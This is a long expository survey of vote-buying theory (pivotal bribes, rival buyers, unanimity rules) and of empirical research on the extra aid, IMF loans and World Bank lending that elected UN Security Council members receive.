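The neighbours' informal agreement failed because each could break it for free. A binding pact would work better. If members agree in advance that anyone who votes yes will owe the others a fine of t, the fine acts as an additional vote cost, and the price becomes

(k + 1) × (c + t),

as long as pivotal bribes remain the cheaper method. With a fine of $500,000, that is $6 million in the committee of 15. Members could even set the fine high enough to extract the buyer's whole gain. But they need money to pay the fines and someone to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do this job in legislatures. Among states, a regional group might do some of it by withdrawing its support from a member that defects.

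Members can also protect themselves by changing the voting rule. Dal Bó adds a first stage in which they vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the buyer's proposal. They want the change, because it would force the buyer to compensate all of them, so the buyer has to pay some of them to stop it. If the change needs r votes, and leaving vote costs aside, this takes

(n − r + 1) × L.

If all 15 members must agree before the committee switches to unanimity, the buyer can block the switch by paying one member $1 million. If eight members can make the switch, the buyer has to pay eight, for a total of $8 million. If any single member can demand unanimity, the buyer has to pay all 15, for a total of $15 million, but then every member effectively has a veto and the committee may never decide anything. The first vote also has to be secret, because the buyer could otherwise rig it with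 the same trick.

For the committee of 15, with nine votes needed, L of $1 million and c of either zero or $100,000, the prices are:

| What the buyer faces | Vote cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| it can make pivotal bribes | none | ten pennies |
| it can make pivotal bribes | $100,000 | $1.0 million |
| the same, but members fine each yes vote $500,000 | $100,000 | $6.0 million |
| eight members can first impose unanimity | none | $8.0 million |
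| it can pay only for a member's own vote, or only for the result | none | $9.0 million |
| six members refuse all offers | $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| the rule is unanimity from the start | $100,000 | $16.5 million |

### Many small bribes

Pivotal bribes are complicated to promise. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff 2024) examines how little a buyer can spend to capture a committee with simpler bribes, which depend only on the recipient's own vote. In the model, members do not know how much the others would lose if the buyer won. The buyer announces its offers publicly and wants to be certain of winning, even if members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for it.

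Suppose two of three members must vote yes, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer that bribes only two members has to offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, for a total of 2, because each is pivotal if the other accepts.

A buyer that bribes all three can pay less. Suppose that each member accepts if its loss is below some cutoff v. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1−v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects a yes vote to cost it

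v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

This is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is slightly larger than that, no cutoff can hold, because the member at the cutoff would always rather accept. Everyone votes yes, and the buyer pays three times 8/27, or about 0.89. Adding a third bribe therefore cuts the total cost by more than half.

With equal bribes, Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove, the cheapest scheme pays at least 3k/2 − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. For a large committee this means at least 50 percent more members than the decision needs. The more the losses vary, the more members the buyer should pay, and it should pay all of them if losses are spread evenly from zero upwards. In that case the total cost is

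largest possible loss × k × P,

where P is the probability that exactly k of n members vote yes if each does so with probability k/n.

If losses in the committee of 15 range from zero to $2 million, with the average still $1 million, P is 0.207 and the buyer pays $3.7 million in all, or about $248,000 to each member. If the buyer bribed only nine members, it would have to offer each the full $2 million, for a total of $18 million.

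The saving depends on uncertainty. If every member had the same known loss, some could accept and others refuse in a way that kept the refusers pivotal, and the buyer would again have to pay k members in full.

Several features of a committee change the price:

- Requiring more votes raises it, at least when a decision already needs more than half of them. With the same range of losses, the committee of 15 costs $6.0 million if the threshold is 12 and $10.7 million if it is 14. Under unanimity it costs $30 million, because every member is then pivotal when the others accept.
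- Doubling both the committee and the threshold, to 18 votes out of 30, raises the price by only 43 percent. Adding members without raising the threshold never raises it and can lower it.
- Having members vote one after another raises the price in a small committee and lowers it in a large one. It rises from $3.7 million to $4.3 million with 15 members, but falls from $5.3 million to $4.6 million with 30, because early voters take the money and rely on later ones to reject the proposal.

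Private offers also make the committee more expensive to bribe. A member who can't see the other offers has no reason to believe that the buyer has bribed more members than it needs, so each member demands a bribe that covers the largest loss it could suffer. The buyer therefore gains from letting members know about its bribes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, judging by a witness's testimony, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

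A buyer can also exploit these doubts with a threat. If it sets aside the $3.7 million to punish members that vote no, and they believe the threat, the buyer needs to have the money but not to spend it.

### A rival buyer

All of these models have only one buyer. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, add a second buyer, who opposes the proposal and always gets a last chance to break up the first buyer's coalition. Each member takes the better deal after accounting for what they lose by voting against their own preference.

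Say that the rival is willing to spend up to W. If the first buyer bribes exactly k members, the rival can defeat the proposal by winning back one of them, so each of the k has to receive at least W on top of the vote cost. If the first buyer bribes s extra members, the rival has to win back s+1, and it is enough to make each of them cost W/(s+1). The first buyer's total is therefore

(k + s) × (W/(s + 1) + c).

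With W at $7 million and c at $100,000, bribing nine of the committee's 15 members costs $63.9 million, bribing ten costs $36 million, and bribing all 15 costs $16.5 million. The buyer should also make every bribed member equally expensive to win back, since the rival will target the cheapest ones.

The largest coalition is not always the cheapest. If c were $2 million, the last few members would cost more than they saved, and the cheapest coalition would have 13 members and cost $44.2 million.

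Extra votes in Groseclose and Snyder's model make the coalition more expensive for a rival to break, whereas in Dal Bó's they leave each member feeling that its refusal would change nothing. At the same vote cost of $100,000, the committee that a lone buyer could capture for $1 million costs $16.5 million when there is a rival.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for the smallest possible majority to form was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the error and fixed it by assuming that the winner does not bribe every member of its coalition.

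A more serious objection is that nothing in real lobbying guarantees one side the last offer. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the model in an experiment where people played the two buyers and the seven legislators followed fixed rules. As predicted, the first buyers bought oversized majorities. Most predictions about how the coalitions would change with the stakes also held, but predictions of the exact number and size of bribes were often wrong. The model predicted behaviour less well when both sides bid at the same time.

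Votes can be cheap even when two buyers compete for them. In *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky 2004), two parties take turns raising their offers until neither wants to continue. In a large election in which each voter cares little about its own vote, the party with the bigger budget wins and pays very little, because the weaker party can see that it will lose and has no reason to start a bidding war. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a rival raises the price because it can make one last bid that nobody can answer. Before a vote in an international body, both sides can usually keep calling capitals until the meeting starts, so it is hard to say which model fits better.

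### Passing and blocking

With simple bribes that cover both losses, a buyer under a k-of-n rule pays

k × (L + c) to pass a proposal and (n − k + 1) × (L + c) to block it,

assuming that members who want a proposal lose as much from its defeat as opponents lose from its success. Each extra vote that the rule requires adds L + c to the first price and takes the same amount off the second.

Pivotal bribes lower both prices. A buyer that wants to block needs one vote more than a blocking coalition, so it pays (n − k + 2) × c. For the committee of 15, in millions of dollars:

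| Votes needed to pass | Simple bribes: pass | Simple bribes: block | Pivotal bribes: pass | Pivotal bribes: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

A unanimity rule makes it very cheap to pay members to block a decision, although it seems ideal if the only concern is preventing bad decisions. One refusal is enough to block, so a buyer can promise each of two members full compensation if that member is the only one to refuse. If both refuse, neither vote is pivotal, and the buyer pays each member only $100,000.

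A rule should therefore be stricter where a bad decision would do more harm than no decision. Strictness suits a body whose existing rules are tolerable. It works much less well for a body that has to act in emergencies, because a paid refusal there can do as much damage as a paid approval.

### Why a vote with little power can still sell

By O'Neill's figure, each elected Council member has under 0.2 percent of the voting power, so its vote almost never changes the outcome. A buyer benefits only from a vote that does, which suggests that nobody should pay much for an elected member's vote.

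Suppose a resolution is worth $100 million to a buyer. If the buyer can buy only one vote and knows nothing about how the others will vote, a 0.19 percent chance of being decisive makes that vote worth about $190,000. But a buyer can buy several votes, and it usually has a fair idea of how the others will vote. If the five permanent members are in favour and no elected member is, the four elected votes needed to pass it are worth $100 million together, or $25 million each.

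In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, a member sells its vote if the bribe exceeds its vote cost plus its loss multiplied by its chance of being pivotal. A member that would lose $1 million and thinks it has a 0.19 percent chance of being pivotal would sell for about $1,900 plus its vote cost. Low voting power therefore lowers the price of a vote, but not to zero. If the same member learns that the sponsor is exactly one vote short, it will want the full $1 million.

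The gap between $1,900 and $25 million leaves a lot of room for bargaining. The price depends mainly on what the seller believes about the other members, so a buyer benefits from persuading each member that the others have already agreed.

In domestic politics, too, some interest groups get favours worth far more than they spend on politicians. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, after Gordon Tullock. Dal Bó cites American figures that put the average ratio of benefit to spending at around 10,000 to one for certain groups. His model offers an explanation, because in it a group pays almost nothing for a favour if it can ensure that no legislator is pivotal.

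Such profits should attract competitors, who would bid up the price, but Dal Bó argues that even a small cost of entering the contest can keep them out. A simpler explanation is that legislators may have granted many of the benefits for other reasons.

### Can a buyer make such promises?

The Security Council, like the other two bodies, normally votes openly, so the votes are easy to observe and any member can work out afterward who was pivotal.

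Making the promise believable is harder. If one of the ten bribed members in the committee of 15 backs out, exactly nine yes votes remain, all of them pivotal, and the buyer owes $9.9 million. Members have to believe that it could and would pay. Louis-Sidois and Musolff stress that the buyer therefore needs a large budget, even though it expects to spend little. A major aid donor could meet that requirement, but a small firm might not.

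A buyer that has the money may still not pay, because no court will enforce a secret promise to pay for a vote. Dal Bó relies on reputation, because a buyer that deals with one committee after another wants to be known for keeping its word. But when a pivotal bribe works, the large payment never falls due, so nobody sees the buyer pay it. The buyer has to build its reputation in other dealings, for example by delivering aid on time.

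The promises governments reportedly made look simpler than this. The American offers of 1990, as Eldar describes them, included no bonus for a decisive vote. This is closer to Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, in which the buyer pays less because members doubt whether their votes matter. Resolution 678 received 12 votes when it needed only nine, which fits the prediction of an oversized majority but would also fit a resolution that most members simply supported.

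The whaling commission's 33 to 32 vote in 2006 fits these models much less well. A majority of one makes every supporter pivotal and able to demand full compensation, so a buyer with enough money and willing sellers should have bought more votes. If anyone did pay for that majority, full compensation may have been cheap because the sellers cared so little about whaling.

Governments also differ from the neighbours in that they meet again. A state that sells its vote against its regional group this year may need the group's votes next year, and the risk of losing them can deter it as a fine would, even without a written pact. But the long relationship also helps the buyer, because a donor that pays every year can reward a vote later without ever having mentioned it.

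## How much aid and lending a Security Council seat brings

In theory, a vote in an international body can cost anything from a few pennies to many millions of dollars. Governments publish their aid budgets but not what they pay for votes, so researchers have estimated the seat premium, which is the extra aid or lending a country receives while it holds an elected seat on the Security Council, compared with the years when it doesn't.

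Kuziemko and Werker's figure of 59 percent more US aid comes from 5,425 country-years (one country in one year) between 1946 and 2001. The country was on the Council in about 6 percent of them. The sample leaves out the permanent members and every country the World Bank classed as high-income in 2003. Countries received some US economic aid in more than three-quarters of the country-years and military aid in nearly half.

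The 59 percent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 155 percent. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, so if a seat made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this large 5 to 10 percent of the time.

### Quiet years and important years

A donor that pays for votes should pay more when the votes matter more. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker counted the *New York Times* articles each year that contained both "United Nations" and "Security Council", and sorted the years by that count into three groups of roughly equal size. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis. Angola and Cameroon, for example, could not have known they would be on the Council when the United States wanted a resolution on Iraq.

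Members received essentially no extra US aid in the quietest years. In the middle group they received about 54 percent more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the most important years they received almost 170 percent more, which is significant at the 5 percent level. That figure hardly changed when Kuziemko and Werker controlled for wars and for how democratic each country was. It fell to about 110 percent when they also controlled for income per person, but doing so meant dropping more than a quarter of the sample.

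The result also held when a list of ten landmark years, such as 1950 for the Korean War and 1991 for the Gulf War, replaced newspaper counts as the measure of importance. When the measure was the outbreak of wars among more than three states, members still received more in important years, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out 1990 and 1991 reduced the increase to about 133 percent, so the Gulf War alone does not explain it. But 16 of the 23 important years came before 1969, so much of the evidence is about the early Cold War.

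Kuziemko and Werker ran the same analysis on development aid from UN agencies, using 4,041 country-years from 1960 onward. Council members received 8 percent more aid on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In important years they received 53 percent more, a statistically significant increase.

Among the five UN agencies that gave the most aid, only UNICEF gave Council members significantly more, with an increase of 63 percent in important years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. In 1995 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed ending or sharply cutting US funds for every UN organization except UNICEF. Kuziemko and Werker therefore suspect that the United States was using UNICEF as a second channel for its foreign policy. It could have done so with only its own money, because donors can earmark their contributions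 for particular projects.

The UNICEF result could also be luck. If a seat had no effect on any of the five agencies, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The UN Development Programme, which Americans headed until about 2000, also gave members more in important years, but not significantly more.

### Before, during and after the term

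To see whether the extra aid comes and goes with the seat, Kuziemko and Werker estimated how far aid departed from each country's baseline in each year around the term. In percentages, their results are:

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
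| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

The increases in US aid are statistically significant only in the election year and the second year of the term. The increase in UN aid is significant only in the second year, and only at the 10 percent level.

Estimates for single years are noisy, so Kuziemko and Werker also grouped the years. US aid was 73 percent above the baseline across the election year and the two years of the term, but only 5 percent above it in the three years on either side. This difference is significant at the 1 percent level, so it is stronger evidence than the 59 percent average. For UN aid, they shifted the comparison a year later because the UN figures record aid when it is paid out. UN aid was 13 percent above the baseline in the main period and 2 percent above it in the surrounding years, a difference that narrowly misses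 significance even at the 10 percent level.

### What a seat is worth in dollars

The average country-year in the sample includes $26.45 million of US aid, in 1996 dollars. Kuziemko and Werker turn their percentages into money by applying them to this average:

- in an average year, 59 percent of $26.45 million is about $16 million
- in an important year, 170 percent of $26.45 million is about $45 million.

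A Security Council seat brings about $1 million in extra UN aid in an average year and $8 million in an important one. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so these sums would be about twice as large in today's money.

Multiplying the average percentage increase by the average amount of aid gives only a rough value for a seat, because the regression weights all countries equally, while a few large recipients pull up the average amount. Suppose one country's aid doubles from $2 million to $4 million when it takes a seat, and another's rises by 20 percent, from $98 million to $117.6 million. The average increase is 60 percent and the average starting level is $50 million, so the estimate is $30 million, but the two countries actually gain an average of $10.8 million.

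The real sample is at least as uneven as this example. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary, is $127 million, nearly five times the average.

Years without any aid cause more trouble, because the regression uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Kuziemko and Werker entered $1 for those years, but the smallest amount of aid that any country received was about $13,000. On a logarithmic scale, going from $1 to $13,000 counts almost 14 times as much as doubling a country's aid. A few countries that went from no aid to a trivial grant on joining the Council could therefore raise the estimate a lot.

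They checked this by dropping the years without aid:

| Type of year | All years | Only years with some US aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | +3% | −41% |
| Somewhat important | +61% | +33% |
| Important | +170% | +40% |

Members still receive significantly more aid in important years after this change, and Kuziemko and Werker call their results robust to it. But the premium falls from $45 million to roughly $13 million, which is 40 percent of the average of about $31 million in years with some aid.

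The 41 percent drop in quiet years is also significant, and vote buying does not explain it. A donor might not pay a member whose vote doesn't matter, but it would have no reason to cut that member's aid. The data therefore provide much stronger evidence of a difference between quiet and important years than of any particular dollar figure.

The premium is also an average over members that cooperated and members that refused. Yemen's lost aid lowers it, so a government that sold its vote may have received more than the average.

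### Loans from the IMF

A seat also seems to bring IMF loans. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Global horse trading*, studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that Council members were more likely to take part in an IMF programme. Countries had a programme in 34 percent of their years on the Council and 28 percent of their years off it. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than ten percentage points.

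Comparing each country with itself reduces the six-point gap to 4.2 points, which is still significant at the 5 percent level. The effect also holds with many combinations of control variables, including debt, investment and income.

Dreher and colleagues argue that lending through the IMF costs each shareholder little and hides the deal from voters at home and in the receiving country. It also gives the shareholders leverage over the borrower, because they can stop the instalments after an unwelcome vote. But the United States has to persuade the other large shareholders, so the IMF is less useful when the large shareholders disagree about a resolution.

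Individual cases can look suspicious. Tanzania first joined the Council in 1975 and entered its first IMF programme that year, though an IMF spokesman attributed the loan largely to the oil crisis. Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million SDR (the IMF's unit of account) in 1981 and 300 million in 1983, when it was on the Council. Across all countries, however, the researchers found that membership had no effect on the size of loans.

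IMF lending also differs from US aid in its timing. Dreher and colleagues used the same newspaper counts and found no additional effect on lending in important years. With controls, only the first year of the term had a significant effect, while US aid peaked in the second year.

These differences would make sense if the shareholders lend early to win goodwill before they know which votes will matter. The first instalment can then create an obligation that lasts through the term. But a premium that doesn't grow with the stakes is weaker evidence of vote buying than one that does.

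It is also hard to put a dollar value on these loans. Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2025), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, report that IMF programmes are on average three times as large as US bilateral aid among countries that receive both. But a borrower has to repay the IMF, so it gains only the difference between the IMF loan and its best alternative. That difference may be large for a government that nobody else will lend to.

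### Easier conditions

Council members also seem to get easier loan conditions from the IMF. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, examined 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that Council members' loans had about 30 percent fewer conditions.

The researchers measured the average number of conditions that the IMF checked in each quarter of a programme. Non-members had 8.3 and Council members had 6.6, about 20 percent fewer. When the researchers compared each country's time on the Council with its time off it, and controlled for factors such as debt and recent elections, the difference grew to around two and a half conditions, which is the source of the 30 percent figure.

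The clearest reductions were in "prior actions", which a government must take before it gets any money, and "performance criteria", the targets it must meet to keep receiving instalments. The evidence of a reduction is weaker for "structural benchmarks", such as passing a banking law, which the IMF enforces less strictly.

Security Council members had noticeably fewer conditions on debt, the balance of payments, credit to the government and prices, but more on the public sector. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments may accept public-sector conditions because failure to comply with them is easier to disguise.

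The number of conditions is a crude measure of how strict they are, since one deep budget cut can hurt more than five technical requirements. The number of policy areas each programme covered did not differ reliably between Council members and non-members overall. Council members seem to get fewer demands, covering roughly the same subjects.

Kenya is one of their examples. Its 1996 programme averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003. But the case is less clear than these numbers make it look, because the 1996 programme began in March, seven months before the General Assembly elected Kenya to the Council. Donors may have expected Kenya to win, and the researchers count the whole election year as a Council year for that reason.

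Kenya voted on 127 resolutions during its term in 1997 and 1998. If it had received the average premium of $16 million a year in US aid, that would come to about $250,000 per resolution. This figure is too low for a contested vote, because most resolutions pass unanimously and require no payment. If the United States cared about only one resolution in an important year, the whole $45 million premium could be the price of one vote.

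### The World Bank, Japan and Europe

As at the IMF, countries get more World Bank projects while they sit on the Council than in other years, but the loans are no larger. Perhaps a large shareholder can more easily persuade the staff to move a project forward than to exceed the usual loan size.

American politics seems to affect whether the United States rewards Council members through bilateral aid or the World Bank. Congress has to approve bilateral aid, but the administration can use its influence at the World Bank without asking Congress for money each time. Foncillas and colleagues find that the United States gives more bilateral aid to allies that support it on the Council, but only when the president's party controls Congress. When control is divided, governments that are not US allies but vote with the United States get more from the World Bank instead. A study of only one channel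 may therefore underestimate the premium.

One hypothesis is that donors with fewer political checks at home, such as China, have less need to hide payments behind an international bank. Any extra Chinese money for Security Council members might therefore be easier to find in direct loans and grants, although the governments that receive it may still prefer to hide it from their own voters.

Japan has a privileged position at the Asian Development Bank, which lends to developing countries in Asia and the Pacific. *Regional Organizations and International Politics* (Lim and Vreeland 2013) examined the bank's lending to 24 countries from 1968 to 2009 and found that a seat on the Security Council raised a country's loans by more than 30 percent on average. Japan's influence, like that of the United States, therefore seems to bring money to Council members.

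The largest premium in cash terms goes to members of the European Union, which are not poor countries. In *Issue linkage across international organizations*, Mikulaschek (2016) used data from 1976 to 2014 and found that EU members received an extra €937 million from the EU budget over a two-year Security Council term. That is about a fifth of what an average member receives in one year, so spread over the term, the increase is around 10 percent a year.

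Mikulaschek argues that EU governments without a Council seat reward the EU's temporary members for reporting on the Council's private meetings and speaking up for their interests there. EU treaties require all EU members on the Council to do this, but France and Britain, while Britain was in the EU, interpreted the obligation narrowly. The other governments therefore turned to the temporary members and rewarded them through the budget, which leaves room for political bargaining. Mikulaschek doesn't think the money buys votes, because EU members on the Council already tend to vote with the United States, Britain and France, and paying them to do so would be a waste.

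If he is right, a seat can attract a lot of money even when no one is buying votes. The same could be true of some US aid. An elected member hears confidential discussions and takes a turn as the Council's president, who has some control over the agenda. A donor might pay for information about those discussions or for influence over the agenda.

### Innocent explanations

Aid may rise simply because a seat puts a poor country's ambassador in the news and donors learn about the country's problems. Kuziemko and Werker reply that donors would not forget a country's needs as soon as its term ended, yet the extra aid mostly disappears within a year of that point. This is only partly convincing, because public attention can fade just as quickly.

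Visibility could also explain why members get more aid in important years than in quiet ones. Kuziemko and Werker measured importance by newspaper coverage, so if coverage itself brings aid, members should get the most in those years. The same applies to their list of landmark years, since wars and crises put the Council in the news.

Dreher and colleagues also draw on evidence from the Cold War, when countries outside the two main alliances had more IMF programmes while on the Council, but members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not. All these countries became more visible when they joined the Council, but only the unaligned ones were likely to sell their votes. NATO members would mostly have supported the United States for free, and Warsaw Pact members would not have switched sides for a loan.

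This isn't strong evidence, because the three groups weren't equally likely to borrow. Many NATO members were rich and didn't need IMF programmes, and most Eastern European countries couldn't get them until they joined the IMF around the end of the Cold War, so a seat could hardly bring these countries more programmes.

The softer loan conditions are harder to explain by visibility. A lender that has just noticed how poor a country is might offer it more money, but it has no obvious reason to ask for fewer reforms. If the reason were sympathy, equally poor countries that are not on the Council should presumably get softer conditions too.

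US aid to a country was no higher than usual in the year before its election to the Council, and it dropped soon after the term. If rising diplomatic standing had brought the country both the seat and the aid, aid should have started rising before the election and stayed high after the term. The drop is especially useful evidence because every elected member must leave after two years, however well it is regarded.

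The increase in the election year is more ambiguous. The General Assembly votes about three months before the term starts, so most of that year has passed before any country has formally won. Donors often know the result early, because regional groups usually agree on their candidates and only about 20 percent of elections are contested. They could be paying future members in advance. But a country whose reputation was already improving would show the same increase.

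Country fixed effects account for lasting differences between countries that win seats and countries that don't. Dropping the countries that never served barely changes Kuziemko and Werker's estimate for important years. In their work on IMF loans, Dreher and colleagues found that the main predictors of a seat are past service on the Council, contributions to the UN budget and troops for peacekeeping, none of which is obviously connected to needing an IMF loan.

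The timing and the easier conditions make it likely that the seat itself brings money, though visibility could still account for part of the increase in aid. They don't show whether any member voted differently because of the money.

### Does the money harm the countries that get it?

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued in 2010 that a Council term is bad for a poor country's economy, despite the extra aid. They found that countries grew more slowly when they served. They reasoned that a donor buying political support doesn't insist on good policies, so the money can help a government keep bad ones.

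Omar Bashir and Darren Lim disputed that aid was to blame. According to Dreher and colleagues' summary, they pointed out that some of the members with the worst economic results had received no obvious increase in aid. If serving on the Council did harm them, it might have done so by giving them enough political leverage to avoid painful economic reforms.

The size of the premium supports their doubts about aid. In an economy of $10 billion, $16 million is 0.16 percent of a year's output. A gift that small seems unlikely to slow the economy noticeably, even if the government wasted all of it.

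Bueno de Mesquita and Smith answered that the problem was "easy money", meaning finance without proper conditions, rather than the amount. Both sides now blamed missing reforms, but they still disagreed about whether aid was needed to cause the damage.

The IMF evidence fits the "easy money" argument, because Council members do get loans with fewer conditions. But this harms a country only if the missing conditions would have helped it, and economists disagree about that. Several studies have found that countries grow more slowly under IMF programmes. Some economists think this is because the conditions are too weak, while others blame the conditions themselves, in which case a Council member benefits from having fewer of them.

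Evidence on how well the aid works is also mixed. Dreher and two other colleagues found that aid donors committed during a Council term did less for growth than other aid. But *The Costs of Favoritism*, a study of the World Bank's ratings of its own completed projects, found that projects for Council members were generally no more likely than others to get a bad rating.

Both findings could be right. A government can build a good road with World Bank money and use the tax revenue it has saved to put off a reform or pay its supporters. The project would get a good rating, but the economy as a whole would gain little.

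## Whether the money changes votes

Elected members of the Security Council get more aid and easier loans, and at least three practices could explain this. A donor may pay every elected member regardless of how it votes, perhaps for information or goodwill. It may pay only the members that vote its way, even though they would have done so without the money. Or its money may change votes, so that a member supports a resolution when it would otherwise have opposed it or abstained.

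Telling these apart would require knowing which members get the money and how they vote when it stops for reasons unrelated to their votes.

| What the donor's money does | Who gets extra money | Votes if the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| rewards the seat | all elected members | stay the same |
| rewards agreement | members that vote with the donor | stay the same |
| changes votes | members that vote with the donor | some turn against the donor |

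Aid and voting records show how much aid a government received and how it voted, but nobody can observe how a government that took the money would have voted without it. Carter and Stone (2014) point out that scholars of the US Congress have the same problem with campaign contributions. Some think donors buy votes, while others think donors help legislators who already agree with them.

The distinction also affects the price. If a donor pays b to every member that agrees with it, and a share s of those members would otherwise have voted differently, each changed vote costs

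b / s.

At the average premium of $16 million in US aid, with one paid member in ten changing its vote, each changed vote costs $160 million. A buyer that knew exactly which members would change their votes if paid could pay only them and spend a tenth as much.

### What Council records leave out

Dippel argues that the Council's voting data can't provide evidence of vote buying. Most recorded votes are unanimous, and the permanent members usually agree on the proposals that come to a vote. It is also hard to match a payment to a vote, because aid figures are annual and the Council votes many times a year on different subjects.

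In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues used UN archives, web pages and meeting minutes to compile a record of every proposal the Council voted on from 1946 to 2015. Of 2,530 proposals, 2,259 passed and 230 were vetoed. Only 41, or 1.6 percent, failed because too few members supported them.

That number is so low partly because sponsors count votes beforehand. A government that expects to lose can withdraw its proposal or never submit it. Failed attempts to buy a majority therefore often leave no recorded vote, and successful ones may look like ordinary consensus.

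Even the votes that did take place contain little dissent to study. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher and Vreeland 2011), which uses an earlier and smaller dataset, reports that elected members sided with the United States 91 percent of the time on average.

A government planning military action may pay for votes on a resolution that would pass anyway because it wants unanimity as well as a majority. Dreher, Lang and colleagues cite research finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A buyer that wants all 15 votes can't use the nearly free bribes in Dal Bó's model, because it can't lose a single vote.

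### Agreement with the United States

To find out who gets the money, Dreher and colleagues divided each year's elected Council members into those that sided with the United States in every vote and those that disagreed at least once. They compared both groups with countries that were not on the Council, accounting for baseline differences between countries and years and controlling for population and income. Their data on US aid cover 6,141 country-years between 1960 and 2015.

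| Change while on the Council | Always voted with the US | Disagreed at least once | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +42% | +1% | 0.037 |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% | 0.008 |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% | 0.132 |

All three increases for loyal members are statistically significant, and none of the changes for dissenting members is. The gap between the two groups is also significant for US aid and IMF loans, but for the World Bank it could easily be due to chance.

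If members' votes are ignored, the same data give an average premium in US aid of only 18 percent, far below Kuziemko and Werker's 59 percent. The two studies cover different years and measure aid differently. Dreher and colleagues also add $1 million to each country's aid before taking logarithms, so a tiny grant to a country that previously got nothing can't inflate the result as it could in the older study.

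These results make it unlikely that the United States pays members just for holding a seat, since dissenting members hold seats too. They also make visibility a less likely explanation, since a government that defies the United States on the Council is, if anything, more visible than one that goes along.

Splitting members by a single disagreement is crude because it groups a country that opposed the United States once in a busy year with one that opposed it on everything. By a later count, the members in that group still took the American side in about 88 percent of votes. But the pattern also appears when the researchers use the share of votes against the United States instead. It comes from votes on important resolutions, and it holds both for votes about Israel alone and when those votes are excluded.

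The table doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's vote. Suppose a country elects a pro-American government shortly before its term. The new government votes with Washington out of conviction, and Washington sends more aid because it likes the new government. The aid and the votes would rise together without any deal. Dreher and colleagues try to account for this by controlling for how often the country voted with the United States in the General Assembly the year before, which reduces the increase in US aid from 42 to 33 percent. They concede that they can't rule out other differences between governments that agree and governments that don't.

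US allies on the Council get extra bilateral aid only when the president's party controls Congress, which allows a rough test of whether the aid affects votes. The researchers who found this also counted votes against the American position from 1946 to 2024. Elected members cast about ten more such votes a year when control was divided, and countries friendly to the United States were among those that dissented more. Council votes don't determine who controls Congress, so it looks like the money changes votes.

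This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. When the United States vetoes a resolution that every other member supports, all ten elected members vote against the United States at once. One more lone veto a year would therefore account for the whole difference. The researchers controlled for the number of votes, the Cold War and the president's party, but not for what the resolutions were about.

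### Dirty work

The United States would find it awkward to pay openly for an unfriendly government's vote. Opponents in Congress can ask why taxpayers are helping a regime that usually opposes the United States. The government receiving the money may also face criticism at home, because sudden American aid would make its change of position look suspicious.

The economist Roland Vaubel suggested in 1986 that governments use international organizations to do their "dirty work". A loan from the IMF or the World Bank has an official economic purpose and the approval of many shareholders. Few voters follow how these bodies reach decisions, and a president can say that the IMF made the decision.

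If the United States interfered with international lenders too often, however, nobody would believe they were independent, and it could no longer use them to disguise its payments. It should therefore pay friendly governments directly and use the lenders only for governments it would be embarrassed to pay openly.

Dreher and colleagues separated countries that had received US aid in the years before joining the Council from those that had not. Previous recipients that always voted with the United States got more US aid but no significant increase in international loans. Countries without previous US aid did not get more of it when they voted with the United States, but their IMF loans more than tripled and their World Bank loans grew by more than 150 percent.

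The size of those last two figures may be unreliable. About 80 percent of the country-years in the sample include US aid, so the group without it is small, and probably few of its members served on the Council. When the researchers measured friendliness by past voting in the General Assembly instead, IMF loans roughly doubled for the least friendly countries. The effect was in the same direction, which matters more than its exact size.

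A rival explanation is that unfriendly countries that start voting with the United States are also opening their economies, which would make them better candidates for loans anyway. If so, other lenders should favour them too. Dreher and colleagues looked at the Islamic Development Bank, which the United States doesn't belong to, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where it has less influence. Neither bank lent more to members that voted with the United States. This supports the dirty-work theory, although both banks serve a limited set of countries and the European one opened only in 1991, so few cases could show an effect.

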